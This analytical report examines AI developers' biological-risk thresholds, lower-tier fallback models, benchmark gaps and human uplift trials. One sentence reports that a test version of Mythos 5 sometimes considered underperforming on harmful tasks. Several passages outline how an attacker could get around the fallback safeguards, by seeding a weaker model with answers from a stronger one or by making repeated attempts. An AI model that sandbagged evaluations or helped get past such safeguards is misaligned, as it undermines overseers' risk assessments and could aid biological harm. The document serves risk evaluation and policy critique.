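
#### The models released since

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again found CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, though "with some uncertainty". Experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 0 means nothing beyond textbooks or a simple search and 4 means rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The biology experts' median rating was 2, which means the help saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert in Anthropic's testing had yet given any model a 4.

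The biology red-teamers who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the newer model as equal or lower, although Anthropic found modest overall gains in capability. Anthropic kept the broad restrictions on Fable 5.1.

Opus 5.5, released later in September, didn't get the exemption that Opus 5 had. This may explain why Fable 5.2 still passes flagged biology requests to Opus 5 instead of Opus 5.5, since a fallback model with Fable's restrictions would block many of the same questions. Customers can no longer tell from the Opus name which biology restrictions apply.

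### How OpenAI classes its models

OpenAI first applied its High class in biology to ChatGPT agent, a product released in July 2025 that could browse the web and operate a computer for the user. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the class as a precaution, much as Anthropic does with CB-1. It took the same precaution with the reasoning version of GPT-5 in August.

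That month OpenAI also released two smaller open-weight models and classed them below High. It based this decision on its worst-case study, for which it had trained the larger model to excel at risky biology. Even that version did worse than OpenAI o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had also classed below High.

OpenAI used a stricter test here than comparing a small model with a large one. It asked what someone who wanted to misuse the small model could turn it into. For a fallback model that stays on the developer's computers, the equivalent question would be how much a skilled team could get out of it with time and money. Anthropic's automated tests of Opus 5 measure only part of this.

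### The rewording of CB-2

Anthropic changed the definition of CB-2 in version 3.3 of its policy, shortly before it had to apply the definition to Mythos 5. It explained the change in the system card for Opus 4.8, dated 28 May 2026. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, describes the older wording as focused on assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new wording, a model meets the threshold only if it can functionally substitute for world-leading specialists across the whole development of a novel weapon.

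Anthropic calls this a clarification of what it had always intended. It says its past arguments for why a model didn't cross the old threshold also work for the new one. That may be true, but it would also be true if the new threshold were simply higher. Evidence that a person can't jump one metre also shows that they can't jump two. To show that the threshold hadn't moved, Anthropic would also have to argue that any model below the new threshold would have been below the old one.

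The new definition matters for Mythos 5 because it puts a model below CB-2 if it helps expert teams without replacing their specialists. Under a definition based on assistance, Mythos 5 might have crossed the CB-2 threshold, depending on how much assistance was enough.

The new question, "Can a team manage without the specialist?", is clearer than "does the model help significantly?", and researchers can partly test it by comparing generalists with specialists. Anthropic also didn't use the new definition to release Mythos 5 without extra biology safeguards. The change seems to matter more for what Anthropic has committed to do in future than for what it did in June.

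Anthropic also changed its definition of "high concern" on a test involving the screening of DNA orders. In June, a model met the definition if it got past every screening method for at least one pathogen. By September, it had to meet all the grading criteria for all ten pathogens on every method. The change doesn't seem to have affected any class decision, but someone comparing the two system cards could mistake the stricter definition for evidence of a safer model. Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts that the results reflect what would work in reality.

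### Objections to the Mythos 5.1 decision

Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably didn't cross CB-2, but they objected to how Anthropic had reached that conclusion.

The decision depends heavily on the opinions of a small number of experts, possibly fewer than ten. Only three chemistry experts rated the model. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it a 0, so replacing one of them could change the overall result.

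The reviewers also suspected that the automated RNA-design test understated what the model could do. People had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (the units of text that models read and write). The reviewers estimated that the tokens cost $50 and that a suitable scientist would be paid about $150 to $250 an hour, and concluded that people had received two to ten times the model's resources. (Their wage and token prices alone imply six to fifteen times, but that leaves out the graphics processor.) Models often do better on hard tasks when given more resources, so a tight budget makes developers more likely to conclude that a model has not reached a threshold.

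Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 and Opus 5 partly answer this question. Both included a version of the RNA task with 24 hours of tool use, two million tokens and reports from earlier attempts. Mythos 5 did better on most measures in this version than in the short one. But Anthropic uses the short version for its comparison with human performance, and the added reports make it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the larger budget. Running the short version at several budgets would be an inexpensive way to measure the budget's effect.

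The reviewers were most worried that nobody outside Anthropic had publicly assessed the decision itself. Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to Mythos 5.1 to assess the risks from automated AI research, but disclosed nothing comparable for biological risk. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, partnered with Anthropic on two automated biology tests, and independent experts graded the exercise with biologists, but neither role involved reviewing all the evidence and judging whether it supported the conclusion. SecureBio had already done something closer to such a review for one of Anthropic's Risk Reports, so it is feasible.

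Anthropic's general position is that a model's exact class matters less once the relevant safeguards are in place. This is a good argument that a mistake about CB-2 would have done limited harm through Fable 5.1, since Anthropic put the broad restrictions on it anyway. The argument is weaker for vetted users, who get Mythos without those restrictions, and for theft of the weights, which a request classifier can't prevent. It fails for Opus 5, where Anthropic left safeguards off partly because of the model's classification. If outside reviewers' time is limited, Anthropic would do better to use it on the models it wants to exempt than on those it has already decided to restrict.

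### Warning levels below the threshold

Another criticism is that CB-2 is the wrong kind of trigger, however carefully Anthropic applies it. Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps a team build and deploy a real novel weapon, so all the evidence is indirect. A developer needs evidence covering nearly the whole process to say that a model has crossed the threshold, but can say that it hasn't if the evidence for any one part is missing or uncertain. Even an honest developer will therefore tend to conclude that the model hasn't crossed the threshold.

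The developer can still add safeguards early, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But no rule set in advance requires this, so the developer could decide differently next time.

The proposed remedy would keep CB-1 and CB-2 and add warning levels between them, based on measures such as how long a task takes with and without the model and how often a human has to correct the model. The developer would choose the trigger points before testing. If a model reached one, the developer would have to apply the safeguards or justify leaving them off.

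In the exercise with biologists, graders estimated that teams using Mythos 5 had done in 16 hours what would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Under such a rule, that result would almost certainly have reached a warning level based on time saved, and Anthropic would have been required to apply the extra safeguards that it instead applied by choice. Anthropic would also have had to run the exercise with Opus 5 or explain why a model with similar test scores didn't need it.

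The proposal doesn't say where to set the levels, which is the hardest part. Time saved on a paper exercise may have little to do with success in a laboratory. Nearly every new model will also save more time than the last, so if developers set the levels low, they would soon restrict every model they had, including the ones they need as fallbacks, while high levels would add little to CB-2. Developers could also start choosing tasks on which their models save less time.

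Google DeepMind's alert thresholds show that developers can take precautions when a model comes close to a capability level. In August 2025, the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its model that spends longer on hard problems, had reached the alert threshold for CBRN uplift 1. It took precautions without concluding that the model had reached the level itself. Anthropic's default for CB-1 has much the same effect. Adopting a similar rule for CB-2 would be a modest step. A model that came close would get the wider safeguards until somebody showed that it didn't need them.

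### Public rules

Governments have mostly left these definitions to the companies. The main exception was a US executive order from October 2023, which classified models by the computing power used to train them. Developers had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

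A limit on computing power is easy to check and leaves the developer little room for judgment, but it is a crude measure of danger. A specialised model just over its lower limit might help only an expert, while a general-purpose model under its higher limit might explain a difficult procedure to a novice. A limit also couldn't have settled whether Opus 5 was safer than Mythos 5, because two models trained with the same computing power can be good at different things.

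The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets a developer classify a model as "similarly safe or safer" relative to a reference model whose risks it has already assessed as acceptable. The new model must raise no materially different risks, score about the same or lower on relevant benchmarks, and have no other differences expected to increase the risk. If it qualifies, the developer can skip some of the required work, including bringing in independent outside evaluators.

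This is sensible for a small model that is plainly worse than the reference. It is more difficult for a model like Opus 5, which scored about the same as Mythos 5 or slightly better. Anthropic's main reason for calling Opus 5 weaker came from outside the benchmarks. A developer in that position most needs an independent evaluator, yet whether it has to bring one in could depend on small differences in scores.

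Companies' own definitions are also gaining legal force. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic's separate compliance framework for the California law and the European code uses the same CB-1 and CB-2 definitions. A change in wording that Anthropic regards as a clarification may therefore change its legal obligations.

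## What tests of the models alone show about the gap between tiers

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its fallback model, Opus 4.8, scored lower on most biology tests, usually by less than ten points. Opus 5, which had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback by August, matches or beats Fable 5's underlying model on most of the same tests. The scores below are for Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, because when a request to Fable 5 is blocked, there is no answer from it to grade.

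### Problems with real biological data

BioMysteryBench gives a model raw biological data and a question about it, such as which organ some cells came from or which gene a laboratory had switched off. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*, specialists wrote the 99 questions around facts they could verify, so the grading doesn't depend on one scientist's interpretation. The model has bioinformatics software and public databases, chooses its own method, and is graded only on its final answer. Up to five human experts also tried each question. For 76 questions at least one expert found the answer, and for the other 23 nobody did.

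On the problems that experts could solve, Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, scored 82.6% and the small Haiku 4.5 scored 36.8%. On the rest, they scored 29.6% and 5.2%. If Haiku were the fallback model, a user whose request was blocked would lose most of the stronger model's ability. Anthropic instead falls back to Opus models, which are much closer to Mythos 5 in ability. In Anthropic's June tests, Mythos 5 scored 83.9% on the solvable problems and Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%. On the problems that the experts could not solve, Mythos 5 scored 46.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 40.0%. Opus 4.8's score on these harder problems was more than ten points above that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to a limited group two months earlier.

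In July, Anthropic dropped nine problems after outside feedback and published new scores. Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on both the solvable problems (90.1% to 89.0%) and the hard ones (49.4% to 46.5%).

Gaps this small don't mean much. Only 17 hard problems remain, so each is worth almost six points, and Opus 5's lead on them is half a problem. The corrections also changed the scores more than switching models did. Opus 4.8's score on the solvable problems rose 8.1 points, from 80.4% to 88.5%, which is more than twice the 3.5-point gap between it and Mythos 5 in June. Dropping three of the 76 solvable problems could have raised the score to 83.7% at most, so Anthropic must have changed something else, perhaps the accepted answers or the software around the model.

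The solvable problems are also close to saturation, the point at which models get nearly everything right and a better model can't score much higher. Sonnet 5, a smaller model than Opus 5, scores less than three points below it on those problems but 15 points below it on the hard ones.

Anthropic's organic chemistry test is a cleaner example, because Anthropic made it harder between June and July. It covers skills such as predicting the products of a reaction and working out a molecule's structure from measurements. In June, Mythos 5 scored 90.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 86.2%. On the harder version they scored 58.9% and 50.4%, so the gap more than doubled although neither model had changed. Anyone who relied on the easier version would have underestimated how far Opus 4.8, the fallback model, lagged behind Mythos 5.

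### Virology questions and laboratory protocols

The Virology Capabilities Test (2025), from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, consists of multiple-choice virology questions that include images. Human experts averaged 22.1%. Sonnet 5 scored 45%, about twice the experts' average and close to the scores of Opus 4.8 (47%) and an earlier flagship, Opus 4.7 (50%). Mythos 5 scored 56% and Opus 5 scored 59%.

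So when Fable passes a blocked virology question to Opus 5, the user gets a model that scores at least as well on such questions as the one withheld. Passing the question to Sonnet 5 instead would give the user a model that scores 11 points lower than Mythos 5 but still far above the average expert on the test. If a novice mainly needs answers to virology questions, none of these tiers is weak enough to stop them.

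The three-point gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 may not reflect a real difference. Anthropic reported the score of Opus 5's best snapshot, which tends to push the score up. For Mythos 5, Anthropic tested an earlier version with its safeguards removed, and noticed that this version sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on harmful tasks. Anthropic doesn't think this affected its conclusions, but even a small effect on the score could matter when the gap is only three points.

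Some differences come from how a test awards points. On two long virology planning tasks, which Anthropic scores from 0 to 1 against a rubric, Mythos 5 got 0.77 and 0.91, and Opus 5 got 0.80 and 0.87. Opus 4.7, an older and generally weaker model, had scored 0.82 on the first task. Anthropic attributes this to Mythos 5 writing shorter answers and skipping small steps that the rubric rewards. On the DNA-screening test, whose real-world relevance Anthropic doubts, Opus 5 succeeded for 7 of 10 targets on at least one screening method, and Mythos 5 for 2.

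The table also includes five narrower tests. For protein mutations, a model ranks altered versions of a protein by how well they work, and its score is the correlation between its ranking and laboratory measurements. For protein design, it writes new protein sequences to a specification, and the score combines how well they meet the specification, how confidently software predicts that they will fold, and how new they are. The organic chemistry score is from the harder version of that test. In the last two tests, the model extends written laboratory protocols in new directions or corrects them. All scores are in per cent and come from Anthropic's July results.

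| Test | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMysteryBench, problems experts solved | 87.5 | 88.5 | 90.1 | 89.0 |
| BioMysteryBench, problems no expert solved | 34.1 | 42.4 | 49.4 | 46.5 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 45 | 47 | 59 | 56 |
| Ranking protein mutations | 36.6 | 40.0 | 47.7 | 45.8 |
| Protein design without tools | 21.2 | 32.0 | 42.5 | 41.4 |
| Organic chemistry | 40.6 | 50.4 | 61.6 | 58.9 |
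| Extending a protocol | 60.5 | 62.3 | 78.4 | 68.1 |
| Correcting a protocol | 62.3 | 59.6 | 61.1 | 66.7 |

Mythos 5 scores higher than Opus 4.8 in every row of the table, but higher than Opus 5 only at correcting protocols. That advantage could matter, because finding out what went wrong is one of the ways a model might make up for a novice's lack of laboratory skill. But scores on that test don't follow the tiers very well. Sonnet 5 scored slightly higher than Opus 5, and Mythos Preview, at 69.6%, scored higher than any model in the table.

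### Predicting whether a viral shell will assemble

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it gave one test as its example of why narrow biology blocks might no longer be enough. The test concerns a harmless virus that doctors use to carry gene therapies into cells. Dyno Therapeutics supplied 1,000 versions of the virus's outer shell, each with a small change, and the model estimated the probability that each one would assemble properly. Dyno hadn't published the sequences, so a model couldn't have memorised the answers.

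The score is the chance that the model ranks a random shell that assembles above a random one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The baseline was ESM-2, a protein language model, which learns patterns from protein sequences as a chatbot learns them from text. Each Claude model made eight attempts under each of five conditions. In one it had only its own reasoning, in another it could use ESM-2, and in the other three it could train its own protein model on public data.

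Anthropic correctly wrote in its launch post that Mythos-class models had beaten the dedicated protein models by reasoning alone, but this result doesn't set the top tier apart. According to the more detailed account Anthropic published the same day, every model from Sonnet 4.6 onward beat the ESM-2 baseline, including Opus 4.8, which received the biology questions blocked on Fable. The result is a reason to worry about biology on all of these models, and it gives little reason to think that moving a user from Fable to Opus removes the danger.

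The tiers did perform differently in two of the conditions with training data. Some of that data came from a different strain of the virus, and relying on it too heavily could lead a model to make errors. Opus 4.8 and the other older models did worse with this data than without it, while Mythos 5's performance stayed about the same. Anthropic took this as a sign of better scientific judgment and counted it among its strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might be near CB-2.

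The difference lasted about six weeks. In July, Anthropic found that Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5, the restricted model, in all five conditions of the test that had helped justify the wider restrictions. Opus 5 did better with the misleading data because it corrected for the problem more consistently.

### Designing proteins that bind

A developer's lower tier can pass its top tier within a month, at least on one task. Anthropic's protein-design test gives a model 24 hours to design binders from scratch. Binders are proteins that attach to a chosen target protein, as many drugs do. Opus 5.5, the lower-tier model, came out three weeks after Mythos 5.1 and scored 82.6% without safeguards, while Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%. Mythos 5.2 then retook the lead with 85.1%.

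Ordinary users can't count on getting the 82.6% performance, because Anthropic restricts biology on Opus 5.5 too. The score matters for vetted researchers with looser safeguards and for anyone who gets past the classifier. When the classifier blocks a Fable 5.2 user's design question, Opus 5 answers instead. Anthropic's comparison has no binder score for Opus 5, so it doesn't show how much capability users lose through the fallback on this task.

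With safeguards on, Fable's test scores depend on the classifier as well as the model. When the classifier flags a question, the score for that question is the fallback model's, or zero if no model answers. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific research that models carry out on a computer, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. There can't have been many such tasks, so the test mainly measures performance in ordinary scientific use and provides very little evidence about the requests that the safeguards are meant to catch.

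OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 68.1% on the same test and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 64.8%, both above Opus 5.5 at 58.7%. Anthropic lists no binder scores for either company's models. Comparisons between companies also can't show how far GPT-Rosalind is ahead of OpenAI's mainline models in biology, which is the gap that matters for OpenAI's tiers.

#### Designs that went to a laboratory

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports stronger evidence, because two outside companies made the designed proteins and tested whether they worked. Claude chose where on each target the proteins should attach, ran publicly available protein-design software, and selected 30 designs per target. Nobody gave it scientific help after the opening instructions.

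When the models worked on all their targets in one 48-hour session, 26.7% of Mythos Preview's designs and 22.6% of Opus 4.8's bound to their targets. In typical campaigns, 10% to 15% do. The two tiers were closer to each other than to the typical result. Part of the reason may be that both used the same specialised software.

The difference between them could also be due to chance. The two rates correspond to about 104 and 88 working designs out of 390 each. If the models were equally good and every design were independent, nearly one comparison in five would still show a difference at least that large. On one target, an immune-signalling protein that several expert groups had struggled with, Opus 4.8 succeeded and Mythos Preview failed. Anthropic doesn't know why. It says it judges its models' capabilities as a whole, and a generally weaker model will sometimes do better in a particular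 area. That is a reasonable way to rank models, but it is less reassuring as the basis for a safeguard, because an attacker only needs the fallback model to be good at the task at hand.

### Whose hypotheses scientists prefer

The gap between the tiers is clearest in a test with no answer key, in which Anthropic had its own scientists compare molecular biology hypotheses from Mythos 5 and Opus-class models without knowing which model wrote which. They preferred the Mythos hypothesis about 80% of the time. The scientists advanced several of the hypotheses to experimental testing, and an outside laboratory working on the same problem independently corroborated one about a bacterial protein.

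This test is the most relevant to a team trying to make something novel, because such a team already has people who can look up known facts and analyse data. The result fits the argument that a fallback model holds back an expert team more than a novice. But a preference rate measures how often raters preferred one model's answers, not how much better those answers were. A model whose hypotheses were always slightly better would get a higher rate than one whose hypotheses were far better half the time. The raters worked for Anthropic, which made both models, and its announcement doesn't give the number of comparisons or name the Opus models.

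Anthropic's other evidence from June also makes the result look less impressive. In the launch post, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as its first model to consistently produce novel and compelling hypotheses. Yet one of Anthropic's main reasons for keeping the model below CB-2 was that its open-ended ideas were weak. Both can be true if Mythos 5 is better than Opus at having ideas but still not good at it, or if proposing a mechanism for a protein is easier than planning a whole research programme. In either case, the 80% figure is better evidence of how the models rank than of what the better one can do.

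The comparison also predates Opus 5, the current fallback model. Anthropic assessed Opus 5 for biological risk with automated tests alone, so there is no matching figure for it. Anthropic could not have inferred much about Opus 5 from an 80% preference over Opus 4.8, because many of the other gaps closed with the move from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.

### More tools and more computing

A fallback model's score depends on how much time, software and computing power the tester allows it, and an attacker can allow it more. In the laboratory-tested campaign, Anthropic also had Mythos Preview work on one target at a time, and its success rate rose from 26.7% to 35.1%, a gain of 8.4 points and about twice the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. The limit on computing per target was also nearly three times higher in this test, and two of the targets were new, so better focus doesn't explain the whole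 gain. Anthropic tried Opus 4.8 this way on only three targets, so nobody knows whether the same setup would have raised its score above Mythos Preview's original one.

The RNA-design test shows more directly how a weaker model does with more help. The model gets RNA sequences with measurements from an undisclosed experiment, predicts the measurements for other sequences, and designs new ones that should do well. A longer version of the test gives it more time, more tokens and eight graded reports from earlier attempts. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 improved in the longer version on every measure except prediction across all the sequences.

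Mythos Preview had written all eight reports, so a weaker model did better after reading a stronger model's work. Roughly the same thing would happen if an attacker got a few answers from Fable before the classifier intervened, then gave those answers to Opus. But Mythos 5 also improved, and it still finished ahead of Opus 4.8.

In the viral-shell test, extra material hurt performance. Opus 4.8 would have done better to ignore the misleading data, but it didn't recognise the problem. A skilled user might have noticed and told the model to ignore the data, making up for its poor judgment, but a novice couldn't have.

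Repeated attempts narrow the gap too. When Mythos Preview solved one of BioMysteryBench's hard problems, it typically succeeded in only one or two attempts out of five, according to The Decoder. Suppose a top model solves a problem 40% of the time and a fallback model 20% of the time, and each attempt is independent. With one attempt, the top model is twice as likely to succeed. With ten, the top model has about a 99% chance of getting at least one right answer, and the fallback model about 89%. Repeated attempts help only someone who can tell which answer is right. Checking is often easy in mathematics or programming, but in biology it may take an experiment, so a team with a laboratory can get much more out of a mediocre model than someone working alone.

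### From answers to laboratory work

Nearly all of these tests end with a file or a written answer. Anthropic describes its RNA and viral-shell tests as early indicators that are necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological sequences. Its automated tests draw out the best a model can do, so the scores are a poor guide to what a typical user would get from either tier. The stronger model's lead should grow with an unskilled user if it needs less guidance, but the lead won't matter if neither model's advice works in a real laboratory.

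The tests show that the lower tier can handle some real laboratory data. Anthropic gave Opus 5 a contract laboratory's raw instrument files for a single chemical sample and a short request in plain language. Within 23 minutes the model calculated the sample's purity as 96.4%, close to the laboratory's own figure of 96.33%. But the laboratory had prepared the sample and run the instruments. Similarly, in the binder campaign Claude designed the sequences, and professionals at the two testing companies made the proteins and measured whether they bound. The success rates show that Opus 4.8 can produce designs that work when competent people build them. That is most of what an expert team would want from the model, but a novice would need much more help.

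## What trials with people show

In an uplift trial, the organisers give one group a model and a control group only the internet, set both the same task, and have graders compare the results. Ideally, the organisers assign people to groups at random, and the graders don't know whose work they are reading. Comparing model tiers requires a third group that uses the weaker model. The gap between the two model groups' results is an estimate of how much help a user loses when a developer moves them down a tier.

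RAND and OpenAI published early studies of this kind at the start of 2024, testing planning and information retrieval with models that are now long out of date. Few trials since then have included two model tiers.

### Opus 4 and Sonnet 4

Anthropic reported the closest thing to a test of fallback in May 2025, when it released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. In this trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had either Opus 4 or Sonnet 4, with the safeguards removed. Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%.

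Sonnet 4 therefore raised scores by 17 points and Opus 4 by 38. If a developer had sent all of these people's Opus 4 requests to Sonnet 4 instead, the uplift would have fallen by 21 points, or a little over half.

With groups this small, the 21-point gap could be partly luck. Anthropic reports a margin for each average (±13 points for the control and Opus 4 groups, ±11 for the Sonnet 4 group) but doesn't explain in its account of the trial what the margins mean. The table gives the standard error of the gap under three common interpretations, assuming nine people per group. A gap of more than about two standard errors is unlikely to be due to chance.

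| If the ± is | Standard error of the 21-point gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| The spread of individual scores (standard deviation) | 5.7 points | 3.7 |
| A 95% confidence interval | 8.7 points | 2.4 |
| The standard error of each group's average | 17 points | 1.2 |

The margins are unlikely to be standard errors, the one reading under which the gap could easily be chance. With nine people, a standard error of 13 points would mean that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 39 points. In a control group averaging 25%, that could happen only if nearly everyone scored close to 0% or close to 100%. Under either of the other readings, the gap exceeds the error, so the people using Opus 4 probably did better than those using Sonnet 4.

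The trial may have exaggerated the gap between the two released models, because the Sonnet 4 group used an earlier version of that model that Anthropic thought was probably less capable. Deloitte's specialists, who questioned both models over three days of red-teaming, also ranked Opus 4 clearly higher. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in parts of the path to a weapon, while Sonnet 4 had improved on earlier models but not by enough to increase harm.

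Anthropic considered a score of up to 2.8 times the control group's acceptable, and a score of five times or more a significant additional risk. Participants using Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those using Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. These ratios depend heavily on a handful of people in the control group. If that group had averaged 20% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 score would have given a ratio of 3.15. With the control group at 25%, even a perfect score would have given a ratio of only four, so no model could have reached the upper threshold in this trial.

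A more basic problem is that the score doesn't measure the chance of success. Every plan contained critical failures, including those written with Opus 4. If one such failure is enough to ruin a project, all the plans would have failed as written, and the 21 points would have made no difference. They would matter to someone who could find and fix the mistakes, because a higher-scoring plan presumably has fewer.

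### Counting the critical failures

Anthropic later ran a trial, reported in its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, that also compared models and counted critical failures directly. It asked biologists with PhDs but no experience in weapons or biodefence to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology task. The rubric had 18 points where a mistake would guarantee failure. Ten people using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, and twelve using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3. A control group of six had only the internet.

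Anthropic says the protocols written with Mythos Preview were significantly better than the control group's, but says only that they were better "on average" than those written with Opus 4.6. This caution is reasonable. In an earlier round, ten people using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, one fewer than the people using Opus 4.6. They had four days to do their 16 hours of work, while the later groups had three. If a slightly different timetable and new participants can give the older model's group one fewer failure on average, a difference of 2.3 between the tiers isn't very secure.

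It's also hard to judge how much 2.3 fewer failures matters in practice. If all 18 points were equally difficult and independent of each other, which is unrealistic, someone who averages 6.6 failures would have about a 0.03% chance of writing a protocol with none, and someone who averages 4.3 would have about a 0.7% chance. The stronger model would make success 27 times as likely, but both groups would still almost always fail. In the trial, nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one from each group had two critical failures.

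Anthropic also had Mythos Preview do the task five times without a person. These runs averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the biologists using the same model. The biologists seem to have added little to what the model could do alone. If so, an attacker without a biology degree might do about as well with the model's help. But this was a written task, and carrying out even a perfect protocol would still require difficult lab work.

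Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a third trial that compares models, this time with novices. Reflection, an AI developer, wanted to know whether releasing Beam would add to the risk from models already available. It gave one group Beam and another the open-weight model Kimi K3, and participants had five hours to write a plan using only their assigned model. A developer could test fallback the same way by assigning people to its top model or its fallback model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't appear to have published a trial comparing two of their own tiers, so there is no equivalent evidence about what a user loses by getting a mainline OpenAI model instead of GPT-Rosalind.

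### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) had 153 novices work in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, whereas the trials above all graded documents. Most of the novices were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. The study randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

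The participants worked alone and with harmless materials on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to pick the right supplies from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. Assessors didn't know which group had submitted each sample.

Three of the tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The models gave no detectable uplift on this outcome, which the researchers had chosen in advance.

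A statistical model fitted to the results of all five tasks estimated that access to AI models makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The two results can both be true, even though they seem to conflict. So few people finished the core sequence that two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting success to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The 1.4 figure is well within that range.

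The pooled estimate uses much more information because it includes results on individual tasks from people who never finished the sequence. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. An advantage in the early steps won't lead more people to finish if nearly everyone gets stuck later.

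I would still treat the 1.4 estimate as only suggestive. Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and its interval includes 1, which would mean no benefit. The interval's upper end is more informative, because it makes it unlikely that these models more than roughly tripled novices' success at a typical task.

In the chat records, participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. For assembling DNA, they needed the models to analyse sequences and recommend specific materials, and the models often got these wrong, which may explain why they didn't help more. Participants with models requested their first materials sooner than the internet group but weren't noticeably more likely to request the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, which makes sense if beginners mainly need to watch someone do the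 work. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to find them less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped.

The trial can't compare tiers directly, because participants could switch freely between models as different as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. But it does limit how much the tiers could have mattered, because moving someone to a weaker model can't remove more uplift than the stronger model gave them, provided they can still use the internet. If the best models of mid-2025 added little in the lab, replacing them with slightly weaker ones would have removed even less.

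That argument applies only to the models of that summer. Models have since become much better at the sequence work these participants were getting wrong answers on. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with a 2026 model, although Reflection has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models.

### Novices at a computer

The uplift was far larger on tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, researchers from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models, gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% for novices with only the internet to just over 17% for those with models, or roughly three and a half times. The paper's headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87),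 is a ratio of odds.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them. Experts without models had scored 22.2%. Novices with models also beat the experts on two of the three other tests that had an expert baseline.

These numbers come from few people. Ten participants without a science background did all the written and multiple-choice work, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people with programming experience did the coding, usually one task each. Alternating is efficient because it compares people with themselves, but ten people can't represent novices in general.

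The results of a long virology design task help explain why the laboratory trial came out so differently. People with models scored 53.4% and people without them scored 58.2%, so the models gave no measurable uplift. The organisers had given both groups the scientific paper that described the underlying method, which left the models little to add. Much of the help that models gave novices in 2025 may have been in finding and understanding information quickly, which is very useful in an exam but much less so when cells keep dying in the laboratory.

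Novices using models usually scored lower than the models did alone. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices using models scored 25.3%. If novices get only part of the benefit of a model's ability, the gap between two tiers could be smaller for them than it is on benchmarks. It could also be wider, because a stronger model might give useful answers to less skilful questions. The organisers added Opus 4 when it came out halfway through the study and found no significant effect on the results, but only 11% of participants used it, so this is weak evidence for either view.

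The study is also one of the few in which people faced a developer's ordinary safeguards. Nearly 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. The researchers conclude that the safeguards barely hindered misuse. That conclusion is too strong, because someone who never mentions a refusal may not have asked for anything a developer would want its model to refuse. The questions came from tests of dual-use knowledge, and developers deliberately let their models answer many dual-use questions.

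### How many people a trial needs

A trial that finds no difference between two groups may simply have been too small to find one. Statisticians describe this with "power", the probability that a trial detects a difference that really exists. For two groups of equal size, with success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

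The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, at which a trial of two equally good models would show a statistically significant difference only 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the size the trial was designed to find.

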